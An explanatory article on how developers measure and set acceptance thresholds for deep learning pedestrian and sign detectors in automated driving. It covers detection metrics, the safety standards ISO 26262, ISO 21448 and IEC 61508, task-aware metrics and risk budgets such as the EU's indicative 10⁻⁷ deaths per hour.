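# When is a deep learning perception system safe enough? Performance indicators, acceptance thresholds and standardisation

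## Performance indicators, acceptance thresholds and safety standards

A deep learning perception system is software that turns sensor data, most often camera images, into a description of a machine's surroundings, including where people are standing, which vehicles are moving and what a road sign means. It uses a deep neural network, a mathematical model made of many layers of simple calculations. A computer adjusts the model's internal values, called parameters, until its output fits a large collection of examples. Carmakers use such systems for driver assistance and automated driving, and engineers build similar ones for railways, industrial machinery and medical imaging. A key performance indicator (KPI) is a number, such as the share of pedestrians the system misses, that engineers compute from test or field data to measure how well the system does one thing. Before release, someone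 must also choose an acceptance threshold, the value an indicator must reach for the system to count as safe enough.

A car's automated emergency brake can use a camera behind the windscreen that takes perhaps twenty or thirty images, or frames, a second. For each frame, a network lists the places where a pedestrian appears to be. Other software follows those places from one frame to the next, works out whether the car is about to hit someone, and brakes if the driver has not. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at the German supplier Bosch, 2020) uses the same pairing of detector and brake. According to the paper, a network is needed because nobody can specify every way a pedestrian may look well enough for hand-written rules to work.

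### Training and testing on labelled data

Training starts with people drawing a rectangle, called a bounding box, around every pedestrian in thousands of recorded images. A computer then feeds the images to the network, compares the network's boxes with the human ones, and computes a single number, the loss, that measures how much they differ. It shifts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this process a very large number of times. Willers and colleagues stress that the network learns correlations between pixels and boxes, without any concept of what a person is.

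A network can score well on its training images simply because it was fitted to them, so developers calculate performance indicators on a separate test set. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so a random shuffle puts near-copies of the same scene in both sets. To avoid this, Willers and colleagues suggest recording test data on different days and in different places. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) cites the example of Cityscapes, a public collection of street scenes that keeps all images from any one city in the same set. A team that repeatedly tests and adjusts a network on the same images also gradually fits it to the test set. Labelling mistakes can raise or lower the score. A reported miss rate therefore depends on the choice of test images and the accuracy of the labels as well as on the network.

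### Counting true and false detections

For each frame, the network outputs boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. To assess these boxes, an evaluator needs a rule for when a predicted box is close enough to a labelled one. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a labelled box is 50 pixels wide and 100 high, and a predicted box of the same size sits 10 pixels too far to the right, they share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. With an error of 20 pixels, the IoU drops to 0.43.

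*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), a study of pedestrian detectors, sets out a common marking procedure. The evaluator goes through the detections from the most to the least confident. If a box overlaps a labelled pedestrian with an IoU of at least 0.5, it is a true positive, a correct detection. A box that overlaps nobody sufficiently is a false positive, and so is a second box on a person already matched. Any labelled pedestrian left over at the end is a false negative, a miss. Three ratios follow from the counts:

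- precision = true positives / (true positives + false positives), the share of reported pedestrians who are really there;
- recall = true positives / (true positives + false negatives), the share of real pedestrians whom the system reports;
- miss rate = false negatives / (true positives + false negatives), which is one minus recall.

Suppose a test set has 500 frames containing 1,000 labelled pedestrians. The table shows invented counts for one network at three decision thresholds, where the threshold is the confidence score above which the system reports a detection.

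| Decision threshold | True positives | False negatives | False positives | Precision | Recall | Miss rate per frame | False positives per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 950 | 50 | 450 | 68% | 95% | 5% | 0.90 |
| 0.50 | 900 | 100 | 100 | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 800 | 200 | 20 | 98% | 80% | 20% | 0.04 |

At a threshold of 0.50, the system reports 1,000 pedestrians, 900 of which are real, so precision is 90%. It detects 900 of the 1,000 real pedestrians, so recall is also 90% and the miss rate is 10%. The 100 false positives across 500 frames average 0.20 per image.

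### Decision threshold and acceptance threshold

All three rows describe the same network. Lowering the decision threshold from 0.50 to 0.25 halves the misses but multiplies the false detections by four and a half, while raising it to 0.75 has the opposite effect. Both kinds of error can hurt people. After a miss, the car may not brake for a pedestrian, and after a false detection it may brake hard for no reason with another car close behind. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead on a highway.

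The decision threshold is thus a design setting, like the sensitivity of a smoke alarm, while the acceptance threshold is a requirement on the outcome. Suppose the safety team demands a per-frame miss rate of at most 5% and no more than 0.20 false positives per image. A decision threshold of 0.25 meets the limit on misses but produces too many false positives, while 0.50 and 0.75 meet the limit on false positives but miss too much. No row in the table meets both limits, so the team needs a better network, another sensor or a less demanding use for the system. If the team had limited only the miss rate, the developers could have complied by lowering the decision threshold to 0.25. The table does not show, however, whether 5% was the right limit.

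Willers and colleagues warn against reading the confidence score as a probability. A decision threshold of 0.9 does not guarantee that nine in ten detections are correct, because networks trained in the standard way tend to be overconfident, and some can give very high scores to inputs far from anything in their training data.

### Average scores and what they leave out

Researchers who compare detectors usually want a single number that does not depend on the chosen decision threshold. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025), a paper on finding runways in camera images, describes the standard metric, average precision. To compute it, researchers rank all detections by confidence, calculate precision and recall at each step down the list, and take the area under the resulting curve. For example, suppose there are four pedestrians and five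 ranked detections, of which the first, second and fourth are correct. Precision is 100% until the detector has found two pedestrians and 75% when it finds the third. It never finds the fourth. With the usual smoothing of the curve, the area is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69.

Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision over all object classes, such as pedestrians, cars and cyclists. For mAP@50, a match requires an IoU of at least 0.5, while mAP@50:95 averages the results over ten minimum IoUs from 0.5 to 0.95, which rewards tighter boxes. These scores are useful for ranking networks, but a car on the road runs at one decision threshold, and a good mean can hide a poor result for one class.

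Researchers in pedestrian detection often prefer the log-average miss rate, which averages the per-frame miss rate on a logarithmic scale over a range of false positives per image. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) lists these scores for CityPersons, a public set of labelled street images. The usual headline figure covers only the "reasonable" subset, which contains pedestrians at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. APD, a 2020 detector, has a log-average miss rate of 8.8% on that subset and 46.6% on pedestrians who are more heavily hidden. Newer detectors may do better on both, but the headline figure still excludes a child stepping out between parked cars while she is heavily hidden.

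Averages can also make a system look worse than it is. Willers and colleagues imagine a car at 30 km/h that fails to detect a pedestrian 500 metres away. The car would need a minute to get there, so the miss hardly matters, yet it counts as much as missing somebody right in front of the car. Abrecht and colleagues add that an average over a test set of mostly ordinary scenes may not reveal dangerous weaknesses. A safety engineer therefore cannot assume that an average understates how safe the system is.

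A miss rate means little unless it is specified as per frame or per encounter, where an encounter is one whole meeting between the vehicle and an object, usually spanning many frames. Tracking software can usually bridge a one-frame gap by assuming that the pedestrian is still there, but a run of consecutive misses is much more serious. Two detectors with the same per-frame miss rate of 10% can therefore differ enormously in danger, if one loses every pedestrian for a single frame in ten while the other misses one pedestrian in ten throughout the encounter.

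### Risk, faults and output insufficiencies

The emergency brake is meant to reduce risk, which ISO defines as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A scraped bumper every thousand journeys and a death every million may both be serious risks, the first because it is frequent and the second because it is severe. Ordinary training does not account for severity, since every example has equal weight in the loss. Abrecht and colleagues point out that mistaking a person for road is far more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck, and that the standard classification loss ignores the difference.

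How often harm occurs depends on where and when people use the system. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions it is designed for, such as road type, weather, time of day and speed. A system designed for motorways may perform very well there but fail on a mountain pass. An indicator therefore supports a claim about safety only as far as the test data resemble the ODD.

Car engineers have long used ISO 26262 to deal with faults in electronic systems, such as a failed memory chip or a programming error that crashes the brake controller. The standard grew out of IEC 61508, a more general standard for safety-related electronics. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) calls ISO 26262 the backbone of safety in the sector. Engineers identify the hazards that malfunctions could cause, set safety goals for the vehicle, and take measures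 against both random hardware failures and systematic failures. The method assumes that the intended function is safe as long as everything works.

A pedestrian detector can work as built and still miss a pedestrian. ISO 21448, the standard for the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers this case. It applies to emergency braking and to every level of driving automation, from simple assistance upwards. Under the standard, a weakness in a component combines with a triggering condition to produce an output insufficiency, which is a wrong or missing output without any fault. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a road sign that requires drivers to stop. The network has never trained on signs like it (the weakness), so when the car meets one (the triggering condition), the network does not recognise it (the output insufficiency) and the car may drive on. If the network instead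 confuses it with another sign that also means stop, the error causes no harm, so counting output insufficiencies is not the same as measuring risk.

ISO uses the term acceptance criterion for a number or qualitative principle that sets how much risk is tolerable. One of its examples is a rate of one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics. A validation target is a value that helps to show that the criterion is met, for instance no hazardous behaviour in an endurance run of Y hours. The examples leave X and Y unspecified, though a manufacturer would need figures for both. ISO also defines unreasonable risk as risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts", which puts at least part of the decision outside engineering.

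### What a standard is and who writes it

A standard is a document of agreed rules, guidelines or characteristics for a product or an activity. ISO is a worldwide federation of national standards bodies, and its technical committees draft its standards. Any national body interested in a committee's subject may join that committee. The road vehicles committee prepared ISO 21448 through its electronics subcommittee. Using a standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires it, and ISO's documents also differ in authority.

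An International Standard is ISO's main product and represents the most settled agreement. According to ISO, a Technical Specification covers work that is still developing or on which agreement is not yet possible. Companies can use it immediately, and their feedback may help turn it into an International Standard. A Publicly Available Specification (PAS) meets an urgent market need through a quicker form of consensus, and ISO must convert or withdraw it within six years. All three can contain requirements that a company may claim to meet. A Technical Report only provides information. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 Technical Report on functional safety and AI systems, therefore contains guidance a manufacturer can learn from but no requirements it could claim to meet.

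ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), began as a Publicly Available Specification (PAS) in 2019 and became an International Standard three years later. ISO has already marked it for revision. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024) is still a PAS.

### Where the number should come from

Willers and colleagues wrote in 2020 that developers often cannot analytically derive the threshold at which a deep learning perception system is safe enough to release. Proposals differ on how to judge whether a system is safe enough and who should set the threshold. One approach starts from an accident rate that society accepts for the whole system and divides it among the components, so that each has its own limit. Another requires the machine to perform at least as well as the people it replaces. Advocates of assurance arguments doubt that any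 general number is enough, and want each developer to make a structured, evidence-based case that its system is acceptably safe in its particular setting. Others want a regulator or standards committee to set a common threshold that every manufacturer must meet.

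## Why a threshold can rarely be calculated

Willers and colleagues write in the closing paragraph of their 2020 paper that some methods for making a network safer come with a performance indicator, but that the threshold that would show the network to be safe "cannot be obtained analytically in many cases". They offer no proof and do not say which cases are the exceptions. The claim only concerns calculation, so people could still set a threshold by agreement or from experience. Since it does not cover all cases, an engineer may also be able to calculate some requirements, such as the distance at which a car must have detected an obstacle.

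### Nine safety concerns, later fourteen

The claim follows a list of nine safety concerns, which are underlying problems that can make a system unsafe or make its safety hard to assess. The paper matches each concern with possible countermeasures but calls it an open question when a countermeasure is sufficient. Abrecht and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the original list, expanded it to fourteen concerns in 2024 after discussions with safety experts.

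| Concern in the 2020 list | What it means | In the 2024 list |
|---|---|---|
| Data do not approximate the real world well | Training and test data differ from what the car will meet | Four concerns: limits on specifying the ODD, insufficient coverage of it, data biases, and mismatch between data sources |
| Distributional shift over time | The world changes after release, for instance when new kinds of vehicle appear | Unchanged |
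| Incomprehensible behaviour | Engineers cannot trace why the network gave an output | Unchanged |
| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Some dangerous scenes are too rare for test drives to capture by chance | Unchanged |
| Unreliable confidence information | High scores can accompany wrong outputs | Widened to all estimates of uncertainty |
| Brittleness | Noise, weather or a sticker on an object can change the output | Unchanged |
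| Inadequate separation of test and training data | The test score comes out too high | Unchanged |
| Dependence on labelling quality | Wrong labels distort both training and testing | Unchanged |
| Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics | Average scores treat harmless and dangerous errors alike | Widened to performance evaluation in general |
| (none) | Choices made in training have side effects, as when protection against attacks lowers ordinary performance | New |
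| (none) | What engineers intend, what they specify and what the network does can differ | New |

Abrecht and colleagues sort the fourteen concerns into four categories: the open world, the data, the network, and its analysis and evaluation. Only the data and network categories are specific to deep learning. A pedestrian detector built from hand-written rules would also have to work in a world that nobody can fully describe, so replacing the neural network would not by itself make it possible to calculate a threshold.

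The 2024 paper's conclusion raises a new concern that gives a further reason to doubt thresholds, although it does not return to thresholds itself. Because a network's behaviour emerges from training, two networks can reach the same score and have completely different weaknesses. If both meet a 5% limit on the miss rate, one might miss people in dark clothing and the other wheelchair users, and the score would not show the difference.

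### What the calculation would need

Consider a car that has to stop at stop signs, and suppose that missing a sign is the only danger. The accident rate is then

accident rate = signs met per hour × share of signs missed × share of missed signs that lead to an accident.

An engineer can rearrange this to find the highest acceptable miss rate per encounter:

highest miss rate = accepted accident rate / (signs met per hour × share of missed signs that lead to an accident).

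Suppose people accept one such accident in ten million hours of driving, the car meets two stop signs an hour, and one missed sign in a thousand leads to a crash. The car may then miss at most one sign in 20,000. If one missed sign in a hundred leads to a crash, the limit is one in 200,000.

The arithmetic is easy, but it requires five inputs:

- an accident rate that people accept;
- the frequency of each kind of situation the car will meet;
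- the chance that a perception error leads to harm;
- the dependence between errors, which connects the miss rate per frame with the miss rate per encounter;
- an indicator whose value does not hinge on arbitrary settings in the test.

### Accepted risk and the mix of situations

Any numerical risk budget starts from an accepted accident rate, which is a social decision and cannot be found by measuring a network. The number of stop signs per hour can be counted, but a single figure for all signs is not enough. Suppose a network misses 1% of clearly visible signs and 40% of signs partly covered by branches. If one sign in a hundred is partly covered, the network misses about 1.4% of all signs. If five in a hundred are, the same network misses almost 3%. Calculating a threshold would require the frequency of every condition that changes the miss rate, and engineers do not know all of these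 conditions.

Abrecht and colleagues explain why developers cannot list every condition a perception system might meet. A description of one intersection might include its lanes, traffic lights and road users, but a camera image also depends on the light, the weather and the colour and texture of every surface. At the level of pixels, the number of combinations is practically infinite. Developers can therefore give only a coarse description of the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is meant to work. They have to collect data under many different conditions and hope it captures the details that nobody specified.

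Rare situations make this harder. Abrecht and colleagues warn that traffic may have a heavy tail, in which unusual events are individually rare but together too common to ignore, whereas in many kinds of data extreme cases are unlikely enough to ignore. Adding rare scenes to the test set helps engineers find weaknesses, but Willers and colleagues warn that it can distort the estimate of how often the network will fail, because the test set no longer resembles real traffic. It is also unclear which scenes to add, because the network responds to pixel values, and a scene that looks ordinary to a person may be very unusual for the network.

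The mix also changes after release. Electric scooters are missing from many detection data sets, and Abrecht and colleagues expect a network trained on such data to classify scooter riders as pedestrians. A frequency that developers measured correctly can therefore be wrong a few years later.

### From a missed detection to an accident

Physics supplies part of the connection between detection and harm. A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres a second. If half a second passes between detection and braking, it travels 6.9 metres in that time. With a deceleration of 6 m/s², it then needs

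13.9² / (2 × 6) = 16.1 metres

to stop. The network must therefore detect a pedestrian in the road by about 23 metres. At 30 km/h the distance is 10 metres, and on a slippery road that allows only 3 m/s² at 50 km/h, it is 39 metres.

The same equations give the impact speed when detection is late. If the network detects the pedestrian at 20 metres instead of 23, the car is still moving at about 22 km/h when it reaches her. The car covers those three metres in 0.2 seconds, or about four frames at 20 frames a second. A developer can therefore derive a minimum detection distance and a maximum delay for a given speed and road surface, and both are acceptance thresholds with a physical justification.

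A developer who knows that the car needs to detect the pedestrian by 23 metres still does not know whether it must succeed in 99% of encounters or in 99.9999%. The required probability of detection depends on how often people stand in the road, whether they step back in time, whether a radar or a human driver notices them, and how badly a collision would hurt them.

The severity of injury alone varies widely. *EPSM* (Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues, 2025) uses an injury model that Saadé and colleagues fitted to data from real pedestrian accidents. It estimates the chance of death from the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. With speed entered in km/h, the formula gives a 40-year-old hit at 50 km/h about a 5% chance of dying, and an 80-year-old about 29%. A miss rate acceptable near offices could therefore be several times too high near a retirement home, even if everything else were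 equal.

Other parts of the car besides the tracking software affect the outcome. A cautious planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed, may slow the car near a parked van whether or not the network has detected anybody. In *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects*, Hoss (2023) observes that it is typically unclear which missed or false detections lead to a failure of the vehicle. He adds that a system with no missed or false detections could still cause an accident if it misjudged an object's properties. For example, when the car has just enough distance to stop, placing a pedestrian three metres too far away has the same effect as detecting her three metres too late.

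### Errors that occur together

Suppose a stop sign becomes readable 37 metres before the line. At 50 km/h, the car reaches the 23-metre point about a second later, so a camera that takes 20 frames a second gives the detector 20 chances to find the sign. If the detector finds it in 95% of frames, how often will it miss the sign in all 20?

The per-frame figure allows very different answers, depending on how the misses are distributed.

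| How the misses occur | Chance of missing a sign in all 20 frames |
|---|---|
| Independently in every frame | 0.05²⁰, or about 10⁻²⁶ |
| In runs of five frames, with each run independent | 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000 |
| One sign in 1,000 is undetectable, and other misses are independent | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Always on the same signs | 1 in 20 |

A billion cars that each passed two signs an hour would take more than five trillion years to miss one completely if the errors were independent, but each car would miss a sign every ten hours if the errors always fell on the same signs. The earlier calculation allowed one miss in 20,000 signs. The same detector would meet that limit if its errors were independent or came in short runs. It would miss 20 times as many signs as allowed if one sign in a thousand were undetectable, and 1,000 times as many if its errors always fell on the same signs.

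Real errors are likely to occur together, because whatever confuses the network in one frame is usually still there in the next. For example, a kind of sign that was missing from the training data stays unfamiliar throughout the vehicle's approach. However, Abrecht and colleagues also describe objects that a network detects only sporadically, even though the video hardly changes. Real detectors therefore probably lie between the extremes in the table, and developers have no formula for calculating where a given network lies.

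Adding a second sensor leads to a similar problem. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss one pedestrian in a thousand encounters. If their errors are independent, both will miss the same person once in a million encounters. If they always miss the same pedestrians, perhaps because a parked lorry blocks the view, the combined miss rate remains one in a thousand. Developers can measure whole encounters instead of assuming independence, but they then need far more data than a count of frames suggests.

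### Settings that change the score

Even a complete calculation would be of little use if the indicator depended on choices unrelated to the detector. Expected calibration error is an example. It measures how well confidence scores match the share of detections that are correct. If they match, detections with a score of 0.8 are right about 80% of the time. To compute the error, an evaluator sorts the detections into bins by score, takes the gap between the average score and the share of correct detections in each bin, and averages these gaps, weighted by the number of detections in each bin.

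Willers and colleagues note that the number of bins heavily influences the calibration error. For example, a network might make 100 detections with a score of 0.65, of which 80 are correct, and another 100 with a score of 0.85, of which 70 are correct. It is underconfident about the first group and overconfident about the second. With two equal bins, from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 1, all 200 detections fall in the upper bin. Their average score is 0.75 and 75% of them are correct, so the calibration error is zero. With four equal bins, the two groups fall in separate bins and the calibration error is 0.15. If the acceptance threshold were 0.05, the network would pass with two bins and fail with four.

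Using as many bins as possible can make a well-calibrated network look badly calibrated. In the extreme case, each detection has its own bin, so the accuracy in each bin is either 0 or 1. A perfectly calibrated network whose scores were all close to 0.8 would then have a calibration error of about 0.32. The right number of bins depends on the amount of data, and choosing it remains a matter of judgement.

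Miss rates also depend on settings. Hoss uses the term test oracle for the procedure that decides which detections are correct, and he lists the choices an evaluator must make to define one. For example, suppose a test set contains 100 labelled pedestrians:

- the network correctly finds 85 of them;
- it finds another 5 but classifies them as cyclists;
- 4 stand so close to someone else that one predicted box covers both people;
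- 6 have no detection nearby, and 3 of these are almost completely hidden behind a truck.

A strict evaluator counts everyone except the 85 as missed and reports a miss rate of 15%. An evaluator who accepts the wrong class and lets one box match two people reports 6%. If the labelling instructions also leave out the three hidden pedestrians, the network misses 3 of 97, or about 3%. The network's output is the same in all three cases, so whether it meets a 5% limit depends on rules that may appear only in an appendix.

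Well-known benchmarks differ in what they count as a correct detection. nuScenes is a public collection of 1,000 annotated driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. According to Hoss's summary, its tracking challenge counts a detection as correct if the class is right and the detection's centre is within two metres of the labelled object's centre, measured on the ground plane. A pedestrian box that is 1.5 metres off would pass this test but fail any test based on IoU, because it would not overlap the real person. The challenge also ignores objects beyond 40 to 50 metres, depending on the class. Its annotators have to use their best judgement when they cannot see an object's outline clearly.

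Hoss concludes that true positives, false positives and misses cannot be defined fully objectively, because someone always has to interpret the scene. He still thinks these counts can support a safety argument if the evaluator defines them clearly. Agreement on matching rules and bin numbers would make results comparable between manufacturers, so this is probably the easiest of the five inputs to provide, but it would not show which result is good enough.

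### Do detection scores predict driving?

If engineers cannot calculate how perception errors lead to harm, they might measure the effect by testing whether vehicles with higher-scoring detectors drive better. Researchers have run several such experiments, and some have also designed task-aware metrics, which give more weight to errors that matter for driving.

Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed a metric that judges a detector by its effect on the planned path. They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded trajectories from nuScenes. For each moment in roughly the next four seconds, this planner gives a probability for every 30-centimetre square where the car might be. The researchers run it twice, with the real objects and with the detected ones, and compare the two results:

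PKL = sum over future moments of D(plan with real objects ‖ plan with detected objects).

PKL stands for planning KL-divergence, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For example, a planner with only two options might assign a probability of 90% to stopping and 10% to driving on when it is given the real objects. If the network misses a pedestrian and this reverses the probabilities, D is 0.9 × ln(9) + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. If the network misses a distant parked car and the probabilities stay the same, D is zero.

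When the researchers removed objects from the scenes, PKL worsened if the missing vehicles were close or fast, as intended, while the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), a conventional metric, stayed about the same. They then showed online workers pairs of faulty detections on which the two metrics disagreed, and asked which was more dangerous. In 730 responses covering 75 scenes, the workers agreed with PKL 79% of the time. This is weak evidence about safety, because some comments suggested that workers had misunderstood the task, and no car drove with any of the detectors. PKL also measures how much a plan changes, not how much danger the change creates.

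Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, tested detectors by using them to drive a car in the CARLA simulator. They trained eight types of detector for lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and saved each one halfway through training and at the end, which gave them 16 detectors. Each drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic, with the same tracking software and planner. They compared each detector's detection scores with its collisions and with its driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations.

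The table gives the strength of the correlation, where 1 means the two quantities lie exactly on a straight line and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Detection metric | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Average precision weighted by heading | 0.742 | 0.894 |
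| Change in the planned path's end point | 0.703 | 0.653 |

NDS did best. Half of it is mean average precision, which matches detections to objects by the distance between their centres, and the other half measures errors in properties such as position, size, heading and speed. Giving nearby objects more weight in average precision raised its correlation with collisions to 0.955 but lowered its correlation with the driving score. Schreier and colleagues suggest that this weighting favours cars that drive defensively, which complete less of their routes.

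The metrics based on the planned path did worse than average precision, which is surprising because they were designed around driving. But Schreier and colleagues did not test PKL. They used the distance between two planned paths, which is the same whether the car swerves towards a pedestrian or away from her. The ranking of the metrics is also uncertain. With 16 detectors, the usual 95% interval around the correlation of 0.852 runs from about 0.62 to 0.95, which includes every other driving-score correlation in the table. Half of the detectors were only partly trained, so the group probably varied more in quality than the candidates a manufacturer would compare just before release, and that variation makes high correlations easier to obtain.

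*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) found weaker relationships in 82 variants of a different kind of system, a model that turns sensor data directly into a planned path without a separate list of detected objects. Two previously recommended metrics had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score in CARLA. The researchers therefore gave more weight to errors in situations where the model was uncertain, which they measured by switching off random parts of the network and checking how much its output changed. The new metric had a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.61 for the best earlier one. The correlation rose to 0.80 when they used several separately trained models to estimate the uncertainty.

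A correlation of 0.69 accounts for slightly less than half of the variation in driving scores. Aich and colleagues give three reasons why recorded data predict driving so poorly. Most recordings are uneventful. A simple error measure treats a mistake towards an empty lane like one towards an occupied lane. On the road, a small mistake changes the car's next sensor input, so errors can build up. The researchers also drove a small remote-controlled car through a pedestrian plaza, where a plain error measure predicted the driving score better than their new metric. Their results don't apply directly to object detectors, but they show that a relationship found in one system may not hold in another.

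All these experiments have a more basic limit, which is that a developer can use a correlation to judge which of two detectors is likely to drive better, but not whether either is safe enough. If every detector in the Schreier study had caused twice as many collisions, the correlations would have been the same. A developer could try to read a threshold from the curve that relates scores to collisions, but that curve would apply only to the planner, traffic and simulator used to produce it. Schreier and colleagues caution that a different planner might depend on other properties of the detections.

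### Weighting errors by danger

Other researchers build danger directly into the metric. Abrecht and colleagues describe work by Lyssenko and colleagues, who account for severity in pedestrian detection. They assemble test data from encounters in which the pedestrian is relevant to the car, and they check whether detections remain stable from frame to frame. The result therefore reflects a pedestrian's relevance and consecutive misses, unlike the ordinary miss rate. Hoss notes that their measure still depends on counts of correct and missed objects, so the choice of matching rules still affects the result.

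Gamerdinger and colleagues combine several kinds of danger in one score between 0 and 1. For each object, they multiply its criticality, which mainly reflects how soon it could collide with the car, by the likely severity of the collision. The worst error counts sixteen times as much as an ordinary one, and the second worst counts four times as much. They then combine the result with a score for lane detection and adjust it when the two kinds of error interact, such as when the car drifts into a lane that contains an undetected vehicle.

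In one simulated scene, the detector misses a car approaching from the left at an intersection. Over 28 frames, the object part of the safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 as the collision approaches. The F1 score, a conventional average of precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 because the detector finds most of the other vehicles, so an engineer could not tell from F1 alone that a crash was coming.

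The researchers also applied their metric to 159 simulated accidents, using statistical models in place of real sensors and networks. Mean recall was 0.950 and the mean safety score was 0.552, partly because the safety score includes lane detection and recall does not. The object part of the score averaged 0.697. Every scenario contained a collision, so the results do not show how the two measures would compare in ordinary traffic.

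A safety score above 0.8 falls into the highest of five bands, "very good". The researchers chose this boundary, which resembles an acceptance threshold. They also chose the factors of sixteen and four, and the formula that makes an object half critical at 2.5 seconds before a collision. Their choices are reasonable, and they report extensive tests to support some of them, but other reasonable choices would give the same detector a different score. They did not test whether cars with better scores have fewer accidents. The metric describes danger more fully than recall does, but it has more settings that someone has to justify.

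*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) takes an approach closer to the braking calculation. It first checks whether a perception error could lead to a collision, then rates the error by the effort the car would need to avoid that collision. Developers can apply it to recorded data without a planner. The earlier braking example shows why effort is a useful measure. With half a second's delay at 50 km/h, a pedestrian detected at 40 metres requires a deceleration of 2.9 m/s², which is moderate braking. At 23 metres the car needs 6 m/s², and at 15 metres about 12 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can normally provide even on a dry road.

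Task-aware metrics therefore close part of the gap, because they can separate dangerous errors from harmless ones. A metric based on braking effort also offers a physical limit, since no error should require harder braking than the tyres can deliver. Willers and colleagues accept, however, that no network will perform perfectly, so some errors will exceed any such limit. A developer still has to know how often those errors will occur on real roads, and someone has to decide how many of the resulting accidents are acceptable.

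## Deriving thresholds from an accepted accident rate

People keep driving although traffic kills, so in practice every society accepts some rate of road deaths. Supporters of a risk budget want engineers to write down an accepted rate for an automated vehicle and divide it among the vehicle's functions and components. Their best argument is that a carmaker that sells a pedestrian detector without a budget still accepts the deaths that missed detections will cause, even if nobody in the company has estimated how many to expect. With a written budget, outsiders can see the accepted rate and dispute it. Engineers can also compare the risks of different functions and avoid working on a tiny one while a much larger one remains.

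The method is well established for electronics. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) explains that IEC 61508 sets target failure rates for functions that work continuously, such as collision avoidance, and target failure probabilities for functions that act on demand, such as a manual safety shutdown. Engineers then derive a target for each component, for example with a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that would make the function fail.

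Existing standards set no probability targets for software, because a program in the same state always gives the same output for the same input, whereas a worn switch fails at random. A neural network is just as deterministic, but Kläs and colleagues reply that the chance lies in the inputs. A network probably still has many weaknesses when it goes on sale, and testers can estimate how often real journeys will trigger them.

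### Absolute limits on risk

An absolute criterion sets a fixed limit on risk. Minimum endogenous mortality, one such criterion from European railway engineering, starts from the death rate of the age group least likely to die, children between about 5 and 15. The usual reference value is 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year. Since people are exposed to many technical systems at once, a single new system may add at most a twentieth of that rate, or one death per 100,000 people per year.

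This limit protects an individual, so engineers need to know how many hours a year that person is exposed to convert it to an hourly rate. For a passenger who rides 500 hours a year, the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, and for someone who rides 50 hours a year it is ten times higher. Nobody has counted the technical systems in a person's life, so the factor of a twentieth is also a convention.

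A tolerable hazard rate limits how often a dangerous situation may occur, whether or not anyone gets hurt. Suppose people accept 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour from trains that run towards undetected obstacles, and one such event in a hundred kills somebody. The tolerable hazard rate is then 10⁻⁶ per hour. Engineers usually translate such rates into a safety integrity level (SIL), one of four bands that also determine how strict the development process has to be. IEC 61508 uses these bands:

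| Level | Dangerous failures per hour (continuous or frequent use) | Chance of failure per demand (rare use) |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |

### The 10⁻⁷ figure in EU law

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains the best-known figure for automated driving. It covers the approval of fully automated vehicles that run in a predefined area, drive a fixed route between two hubs or park themselves. A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an "indicative aggregated acceptance criteria", based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each run ten hours a day would cause about one death every three years.

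The footnote sets no binding limit. Manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria and may use other metrics and methods if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules, mainly for automated parking, but left the annex containing the footnote unchanged.

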